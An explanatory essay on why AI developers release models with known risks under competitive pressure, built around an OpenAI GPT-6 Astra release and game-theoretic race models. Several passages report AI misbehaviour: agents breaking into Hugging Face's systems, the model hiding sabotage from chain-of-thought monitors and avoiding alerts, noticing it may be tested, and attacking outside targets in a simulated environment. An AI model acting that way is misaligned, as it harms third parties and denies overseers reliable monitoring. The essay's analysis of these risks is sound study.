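# Why AI developers keep deploying systems with known risks under competitive pressure

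## What a risky deployment decision is, and who is competing

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for a tendency to act outside its instructions. Testers quite often find such problems, and developers have released models despite them, usually with restrictions and often saying that rivals left them little choice. Much of the theory that might explain this predates the companies and comes from game theory and studies of how organisations handle warnings.

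### What a developer decides, and on what evidence

A developer deploys a model, or puts it to use, in stages. It first has to decide whether to continue training, because a model in training already runs code and uses tools, and can do damage with them. The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's employees use the model, including for research on later models. The developer may then give restricted access to selected outsiders, such as security teams whose identity it has checked, or release the model to paying customers and the public. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and cannot take them back once others have copied them.

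AI systems can cause harm well before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time and were not working for a customer.

The developer decides whether to deploy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI, 2026). By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to outside users, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders disagree about how strong OpenAI's internal review is. The Financial Times reported that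 in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (*OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin, 2026).

Most of the evidence also comes from the developer. Capability evaluations measure the most dangerous things a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. Alignment evaluations test whether it stays within bounds when a forbidden shortcut would help it finish a task. Red-teamers attack the safeguards to see what gets through. The company compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards before training or deployment continues. At release, it publishes many of the results in a system card. Outside testers contribute, but under tight limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with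 GPT-6 Astra, for example.

### When a risk counts as known

A known risk is a danger that the developer's own tests, its staff or outside evaluators had reported before the decision to deploy. A danger that nobody had seen points to a gap in testing, so it isn't a case of deploying despite a known risk. The danger in the Hugging Face break-in was partly unseen. According to OpenAI, the break-in revealed weaknesses in its training and testing set-up, and the company has since been developing tests of how agents communicate with one another. If OpenAI had run the same exercise again in August with the same network controls, the risk would have been known.

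It is harder to tell when a developer has reduced a known danger enough that deployment is no longer risky. When a car maker fixes a brake fault, the brakes can be checked against an agreed standard, but most frontier models have no such standard. OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a critic can look at the same results and conclude that the risk remains.

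### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good case to examine because the company published so much about it beforehand. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

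The finding rested partly on trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but gave it no hints. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used web browser. That version turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An attack on the core of an operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI applied the Critical label despite somewhat milder results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

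The other warning was about oversight. Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which automated monitors check for signs of misconduct. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much those monitors could learn from Astra's chains, which tend to be shorter and leave out incriminating details. Astra is also much better than earlier models at shaping its reasoning on request. When testers asked for odd constraints, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of roughly a thousand tokens (word fragments), compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the model before that. When instructed to commit sabotage and hide it, Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages OpenAI's security team, although a sensitive monitor that saw all of its actions caught nearly every attempt. Gizmodo pointed out at the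 launch that OpenAI's researchers had co-written a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but fragile.

Both risks were therefore known, and OpenAI responded first with internal measures. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting a big one on 28 August. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all internal use that involved tools, and required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

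OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to outside users in stages. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). The strongest cyber functions went to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow. In one of OpenAI's own tests, which involved writing demonstration attacks for software flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks in its default form and 92% with the defenders' access. OpenAI also put a monitor on most tool-using work by customers, which can pause or end a session. The monitor runs alongside the work, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. On one kind of connection for software developers, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the session.

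OpenAI justified the deployment by arguing that these safeguards were sufficient, that defenders need such tools to find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last claim has the most supporting data. In a test built after the Hugging Face incident, Sol mounted a substantial attack on a planted off-limits target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model, which produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI wrote that such results made it "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public" despite the loss of monitorability.

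OpenAI treated the two known risks differently. It added safeguards that directly target cyber misuse and measured their effect. It did not restore the monitors' view of Astra's reasoning. Instead, it extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model and relied mainly on Astra's own alignment to prevent misconduct, which makes the alignment tests especially important. OpenAI reported a weakness in those tests. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples at one setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

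Before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a less reassuring result. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra tried to attack outside targets, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software that others rely on. It did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the rules clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and AISI could not yet tell how much that influenced its actions. The system card gave no figure for Sol on this test, so the result does not show whether the newer model behaves better or worse in such a setting, but the behaviour was already a known risk on the day of release.

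Someone who trusts the alignment tests and cares most about defenders can still defend the decision. OpenAI also later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own standards. But the company promised only that it would not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it did not publish.

### Who is competing, and for what

*Path to Astra* does not mention rivals, but OpenAI compared Astra with one in its sales material, telling business customers that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the launch in plainer commercial terms, as an attempt to recover from the Hugging Face episode by a company that had fallen behind in its pace of releases. This is an analyst's interpretation and does not establish why the people who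 approved the release did so.

OpenAI's main American competitors are Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Its Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, several of which publish their models' weights. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-5, the previous version of its flagship, just over a year before GPT-6 Astra. Constellation Research still judged OpenAI slow compared with both its rivals and the developers who publish weights.

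Developers compete most obviously for customers, since a business that finds a better model elsewhere can often switch with little trouble. They also need capital, because they pay for a model long before it earns anything, and investors look at who is ahead. They compete for a fairly small pool of researchers, many of whom want to work on the strongest systems and can move to a rival. Computing power is scarce as well. Axios reported that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas, and chips used for monitoring or left idle during a pause are not training the next model. National standing is also at stake. Officials in Washington and Beijing treat a lead in AI as a source of economic and military strength, which gives a developer an argument against delay that a maker of ordinary software would not have.

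### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game theory model of rivals who would all gain from restraint but fail to show it. Two players each choose, without a binding agreement, to cooperate or to defect. Here, cooperating means holding a model back until its safeguards are ready, and defecting means deploying it before then. The numbers below are one firm's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

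| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Firm deploys early | 5 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the firm gets 3 by also holding back and 5 by deploying early, when it has the market to itself. If the rival deploys early, the firm gets 0 by holding back and 1 by deploying early. Deploying early is better for the firm in both cases, so two self-interested firms both do it and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

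Whether the firms face a dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, which the risk of early deployment can change. Suppose a firm that deploys early also bears an expected loss from accidents, lawsuits or a ruined reputation. If the loss is below 1, the dilemma remains. If it is between 1 and 2, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. If it is above 2, each firm does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. These payoffs exclude harm to outsiders, so a firm can find it rational to run a risk that the public would refuse.

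The model also treats readiness as a plain fact, but the Astra release shows how open to dispute it is. OpenAI delayed, added safeguards and then deployed. That counts as cooperating if one thinks the safeguards were ready, and as defecting if not.

There are four proposed explanations for why developers persist. The first, rivalry, is that a developer expects to lose ground if it waits while others deploy, so deploying is its best response to them. The second, commitment, is that a company finds it hard to stop when warnings arrive because it has already invested money, made promises and staked its reputation. The third, precedent, is that people come to accept a risk because earlier releases did no visible harm or because the rest of the industry takes the same risk. Some safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which let a company change its safeguards in response to what rivals do.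 The fourth, which developers tend to give themselves, is that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier and deploying than by leaving the field to less careful ones.

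## The view that rivalry leaves each firm no better choice

Under the rivalry explanation, developers may deploy risky systems without being ignorant or careless. The leaders of every frontier developer could read the same worrying test results, believe them and fear a catastrophe, yet each may still decide to deploy. A firm that moves faster keeps most of the benefit for itself, in customers, investment and a better chance of leading the industry. If the faster pace ends in disaster, its rivals and the public suffer too, so the firm bears only part of the danger it has added, and the part that falls on others is called the hazard externality.

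Holding back also gives a firm only limited protection. If its rivals carry on, it still faces any disaster they cause and loses ground in the market. A developer can therefore publicly regret the race and keep competing without contradicting itself.

Economists and AI researchers have examined this reasoning with race models, in which competitors trade safety for speed to win a prize for finishing first. Researchers can use these models to check whether the reasoning is coherent and which assumptions it depends on, but not to determine why a particular company released a particular system.

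### Two teams that know where they stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works; otherwise, the system causes a disaster.

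A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and its expected payoff is then about s − d. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard expects s(1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as

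s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = d/e, its lead divided by enmity, or complete safety if d/e is above 1.

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2. The leader chooses safety of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, for a payoff of 0.05. It would gain nothing by doing so, because its payoff from letting the leader win is also 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could overtake with safety just under 0.3, and would much prefer that payoff to the 0.1 it could expect from letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose safety of 0.75 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

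Neither team in this example has misjudged anything, but both would be better off if the laggard could make a binding promise not to overtake, because the leader would then choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.05 to 0.2. If the promise were not binding, however, the laggard could get almost 0.8 by breaking it once the leader had slowed down.

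Lower enmity increases the leader's safety. In the first example, halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

Less intuitively, they found that the danger can rise when teams know more about capabilities. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, only their own, or no one's. The danger also depends on how widely capabilities vary, because skimping on safety gains little when skill differences are large. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when teams know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when all capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its safety sharply, while a team that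 knows nothing can only respond to the average race.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With five teams instead of two, the three figures become 60%, 67% and 67%. The chance falls, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

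Frontier developers publish test scores and try each other's products, so they know roughly who is ahead. That puts them near the case where information is public. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were closer to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Developers today may know their rank but still not know how far they are from solving the problem.

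### When the firm behind gambles

In that model, the more capable team always wins when capabilities are public, so the laggard never deploys anything, but its threat to overtake still does damage. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let the laggard deploy and possibly win. The competitors in their model are states seeking a military or political advantage, but they face a choice similar to a developer's.

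Each state in the model has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and can learn more over time. In every period, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Until a state reaches the third level, any deployment can cause a disaster that harms both sides, and the most powerful version is the riskiest.

A laggard gambles when it badly wants to stop its rival from winning and its cruder technology has a decent chance of beating the rival's. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If the laggard cares less about losing, or its technology is too weak to win, it waits, and a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one. Stafford and colleagues therefore qualify the earlier result that a bigger lead is always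 safer. They also found that a leader facing a reckless laggard may deploy sooner to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

In their model, safety improvements can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states always deployed their most powerful versions when each deployment carried less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard could hold back, and above 20% the leader could as well. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer, but the overall chance of disaster would rise because both states would then always deploy their most powerful versions. Once both are already doing so, further safety improvements do reduce the danger.

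### Whether more competitors make the race worse

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

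Beyond a critical market size, the firms in the model keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. An article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the same article, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita applies the model to company leaders who call for regulation while spending billions on development. A firm can want a limit that binds everyone, because that would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, and still see no point in limiting only itself.

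The model also implies that restricting computing power would not always reduce risk. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but in a market with few firms it can lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. In a market with more firms, it raises the risk.

Mattias Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) assumes that the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted system. In the model, looser restrictions also make a system more powerful and so more likely to win. A firm that is stricter than its laxest rival therefore weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match that rival. All the firms end up equally reckless, even if some value winning much less than others, and the firm that values winning most determines how cautious the group can be.

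In this setting, two competitors can be the worst number when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. With more competitors, a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins, so each firm has less reason to try it. Polborn also found that if a slightly stronger system is almost certain to win, every firm drops its restrictions entirely, however little winning is worth to it.

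The two papers disagree about how the number of firms affects safety because they describe different dangers and make different assumptions about what firms give up to be careful. In one, more firms divide a fixed pool of resources that safety also draws on. In the other, a firm that holds back loses only competitive strength, and one lax firm can put everyone at risk. Neither paper supports a general rule that breaking up or merging AI companies would make them safer.

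### How much the contest and the hazard externality add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much faster rival developers go than they would under a single limit that binds them all. In Gan's model, three firms pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

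In this model, going slower gives safety research more time, so the firms know more by the time they reach each new level of capability. It also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. In Gan's main case, the safety benefit of the extra research outweighs the added risk. A catastrophe at any firm wipes out the value of all three firms.

The firms also compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving early improves a firm's odds of winning it. A firm a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one-third of the time when all three are level.

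Gan then works out when a firm would accept one more month of delay. The extra month has to reduce the danger enough to make up for what the firm loses by waiting. Gan calls this required reduction the hurdle, and it applies to cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period.

If a common rule slows all three firms together, no firm's odds of winning change, and their only loss is that the money arrives later. Gan uses a discount rate of 0.25% a month, so the group should accept any month of delay that lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%.

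A firm choosing alone counts only its own loss if its research causes a catastrophe. That is a third of the loss to the three firms, so the month has to remove three times as much hazard before waiting pays. The hurdle rises to 0.75%, and the extra 0.50% is the hazard externality. The firm would also fall behind in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5%. The full formula is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

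where N is the number of firms, r the discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, that is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. A delay that removed 5% would be well worth it for the three firms together, yet each of them would refuse it on its own.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
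|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule that maximises the firms' joint payoff would nearly stop capability research for years. Gan leaves out of that payoff what customers lose by waiting for better models and what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe. The rule therefore shows how far rivalry pushes the firms from their shared interest, and a government weighing the public's interest might choose a different pace. A rule limited to 12 months of delay would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

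The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability, then solved for the strength of contest that would make them do so. The contest adds so much to the hurdle mostly because of that assumption. The calculation shows only that if firms race that fast in the face of that much danger, impatience and the hazard externality, which together come to 0.75% a month, are far too weak to explain it.

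The contest's share of the danger also depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, about 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each firm bear all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining drop to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A firm that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

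The balance changes when the starting danger is lower. When Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule reduced that chance to 3.8%. The contest explained 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, for an average of 44%, which is less than the hazard externality explained. If the starting chance is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest fits the assumed pace, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push firms beyond it. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although Gan points out that the chance should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than in such general estimates. No strength of contest fits the assumed pace if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, either. Someone who thinks the danger is modest can accept that rivalry speeds firms up while rejecting most of the damage in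 the table.

### What slows the firms in Gan's model

Adding firms speeds up the race. In Gan's main set-up, the hurdle is 5.0% a month with two firms, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two firms finish in 27.7 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five firms put as much computing power as they can into capability, finish in 14.6 months and face an 81% chance. This set-up assumes that the number of firms doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each new firm brings its own fixed amount of hazard, each may do less capability research as the field grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one firm to five.

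One firm's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. When a single firm cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the improvement comes from the firm's own cut. If the rivals had not slowed at all, the chance would be about 61% by Gan's formula. The proportion is similar for milder restraint. If one firm cuts to 10% and its rivals adjust, the chance falls to 68%, while a common rule at 10% would lower it to 52%.

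Rivals do not always slow down in response, either. Gan finds that, for small changes, they slow down if the prize is large compared with what a firm keeps without winning it, and speed up if the prize is small. The Harris School of Public Policy article is more hopeful, reporting that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In both models, a firm has to make its commitment believable, but in Gan's, a promise to keep to the common pace is not believable because the firm would gain by speeding up again.

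In theory, open publication is more effective. If every firm published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each firm's research would also advance the whole industry, bringing everyone's payoff closer and raising everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each firm would then weigh payoff against danger as a common rule would, and slow to the pace that rule would set.

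Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information made races more dangerous. In their model, teams learn who is ahead, but the lead does not change. If publication reduced the lead to zero, their formula would give a safety level of zero, because either team could still win by taking fewer precautions. Gan excludes this possibility by holding safety effort fixed. Publication might therefore remove one reason to hurry but leave firms competing to skip precautions. Gan acknowledges that real publication would also come late, cover only part of the research and help foreign rivals.

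Gan applied the same model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In the model, each firm still gains as much from speeding up, so the accord does not slow the race.

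Audits could still make the race safer by leading firms to do more safety work. If every firm raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if firms did not respond by shifting more of the rest of their computing power from serving customers to capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on pace, the chance would be 4.1%. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance to 63% at the old pace, but firms would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of offset between states.

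The calculation does not cover how well the auditors do their job. An auditor who persuaded a board to hold back a dangerous system would prevent harm, but a model of research spending cannot represent that benefit. Gan's result is evidence that the accord will not reduce the pressure to hurry, but it does not show that the accord will do no good.

### If being first matters less

In all these models, the winner gets a reward, and the danger falls quickly as that reward shrinks. In Gan's main case, halving the effect of a head start lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 29 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that do not mind losing choose complete safety.

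Firms could shrink the reward for winning themselves by promising in advance to share an exceptional profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* presents a model in which such a promise can, in theory, produce complete safety and leave every firm better off. The promise works best when the race is most dangerous, because firms then gain most from sharing the risk. But they have to agree before a clear leader emerges, because a firm that already expects to win has more to lose by sharing.

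It is uncertain how much a frontier developer gains from being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several advantages: early users supply data that improves the product, a system that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace, and a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next one faster. These advantages are weaker where customers can easily switch. Gan did not estimate the value of a head start from sales or market shares. The case that being first is worth a lot is strongest if AI soon does much of AI research, since a small lead could then grow. The case is considerably weaker for an ordinary product release when a rival's version is due in a few months.

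### If safety does not cost speed

The second assumption is that precautions slow a developer down or weaken its product. Armstrong and colleagues show that this matters little if teams differ enough in skill. Cutting corners then gains a team almost nothing, and the danger approaches zero even when the teams are bitter rivals.

Whether the assumption holds for AI depends on the precaution. OpenAI's extra monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in uses scarce computing power that it could otherwise use to compete. But OpenAI also made Astra's good behaviour a selling point. Customers will pay for an AI agent that stays within its instructions because they suffer when it doesn't. Economists have built models in which competition raises safety for similar reasons. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against attacks on others. The rivalry account therefore works much better for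 precautions that mainly protect outsiders than for those that also improve the product.

### If the developer pays for the disaster

The third assumption concerns who suffers in a disaster. If a disaster harmed only the firm that caused it, the hazard externality would be gone, but firms could still race. Stafford and colleagues found the same main patterns in a version of their model where a disaster harms only whoever deployed the technology. A competitor that minds losing enough will risk its own safety. Gan likewise found that a 33% chance of catastrophe remains even when each firm bears all the hazard it adds.

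Courts and legislators could make developers liable for more of the harm they cause. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) treats the decision to build AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or postpone. Waiting has value because the firm may learn more, but the fear that a rival will move first can destroy that value. Tan derives a minimum level of private liability that would restore the value of waiting, and argues that the race stops only if firms bear the cost of ruin. But a firm can pay no more than it owns, and the catastrophes in these models could destroy far more than that.

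Choi and colleagues examined liability together with the timing of deployment, and their results give the least support to a simple explanation based on rivalry. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it further and release it later. Releasing now wins a larger market share and reveals whether the system is safe. If one system is unsafe, the other probably is too, because developers use similar methods.

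Rivalry can make both firms release too early, but a firm may also wait, letting its rival take the risk and learning from what happens. As the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing later than would be best for them jointly. If the probability is high enough, neither releases early, whether they compete or not. Gan describes a similar pattern in work by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, where two firms can race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. In these models, a selfish firm should therefore stop if a test shows a high enough risk, at least while the firm itself would suffer from the harm.

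Choi and colleagues do not recommend making developers pay for all the harm they cause, because developers do not receive all the benefits either. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns in profit, the firm should be liable for a third of the harm. This rule would align the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm could still rush to get ahead of the other. Reducing the advantage of being first would lessen that rush, but they doubt that governments have good tools for doing so and think direct regulation of risky releases may be justified.

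In some of their cases, each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, and both waiting would be just as stable. They call this a race driven by fear of missing out. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which deploying early is better whatever the rival does. A forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects that comparison in its title. One reason to doubt the comparison is that a firm that sees a serious chance of losing control of its own system may prefer to wait if others wait. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly may also have reasons to cooperate that are missing from a single race. A firm in a race driven by fear of missing out has a better choice than deploying early if it has good grounds to believe that its rivals will wait too.

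## The view that past commitments make it hard to stop

A developer may also keep going even when no rival forces it to, because stopping would mean admitting that much of what it has spent and promised was a mistake. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in.

Race models leave out past commitments, because the firms in them compare only the future costs and benefits of each choice. Economists regard that as the right way to decide, since money already spent is a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover whatever it does next. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, described how people come to depart from that rule. After a setback, they can often hope to recover their losses by committing more money to the same course. If they lose that money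 too, they have even more to recover.

### Staw's experiment

Research on escalation began with an experiment that Staw reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling income. The company had an extra $10 million for development, which could go to only one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half the students chose the division themselves, and the other half read that another executive had chosen it.

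All the students then saw the next five years of results. Half of each group saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest saw the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. The table gives the average amount that went to the division chosen the first time.

| | Chosen division recovered | Chosen division kept losing money |
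|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Another executive made it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

In Staw's experiment, students split $20 million between two divisions of a company. Only the students who had themselves picked a losing division earlier gave it clearly more than half. They gave it over $3.5 million more than students who had inherited the same bad result. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that the students wanted their first decision to turn out right.

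The comparison between the two rows matters because nobody can say what the correct split was, since a struggling division may need money more than a healthy one does. Researchers therefore use people who did not make the first decision as a more or less impartial standard, as Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) point out in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*.

That standard has a flaw. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argued in *Preference-based escalation* that people who choose an option usually prefer it, while a group that inherits the option includes some who would have chosen the other one. The choosers may invest more because they still prefer their option, not because they need to justify themselves. The same problem arises with AI companies, whose founders and early staff were mostly people who already thought building advanced AI was a good idea.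 They could be persisting more because of that belief than because of anything they have since spent.

### How well the finding holds up

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because it might also make people remember the material better. If self-justification causes the effect, the missing step could be important, and company leaders constantly have to justify their strategies.

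Older attempts to reproduce the effect had already given mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, recreated the condition in which Staw's students had given the most money and saw no escalation. Some participants even cut funding for the division they had chosen. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design.

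Two recent studies are more favourable. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people did react differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports "partial support" for Staw's result.

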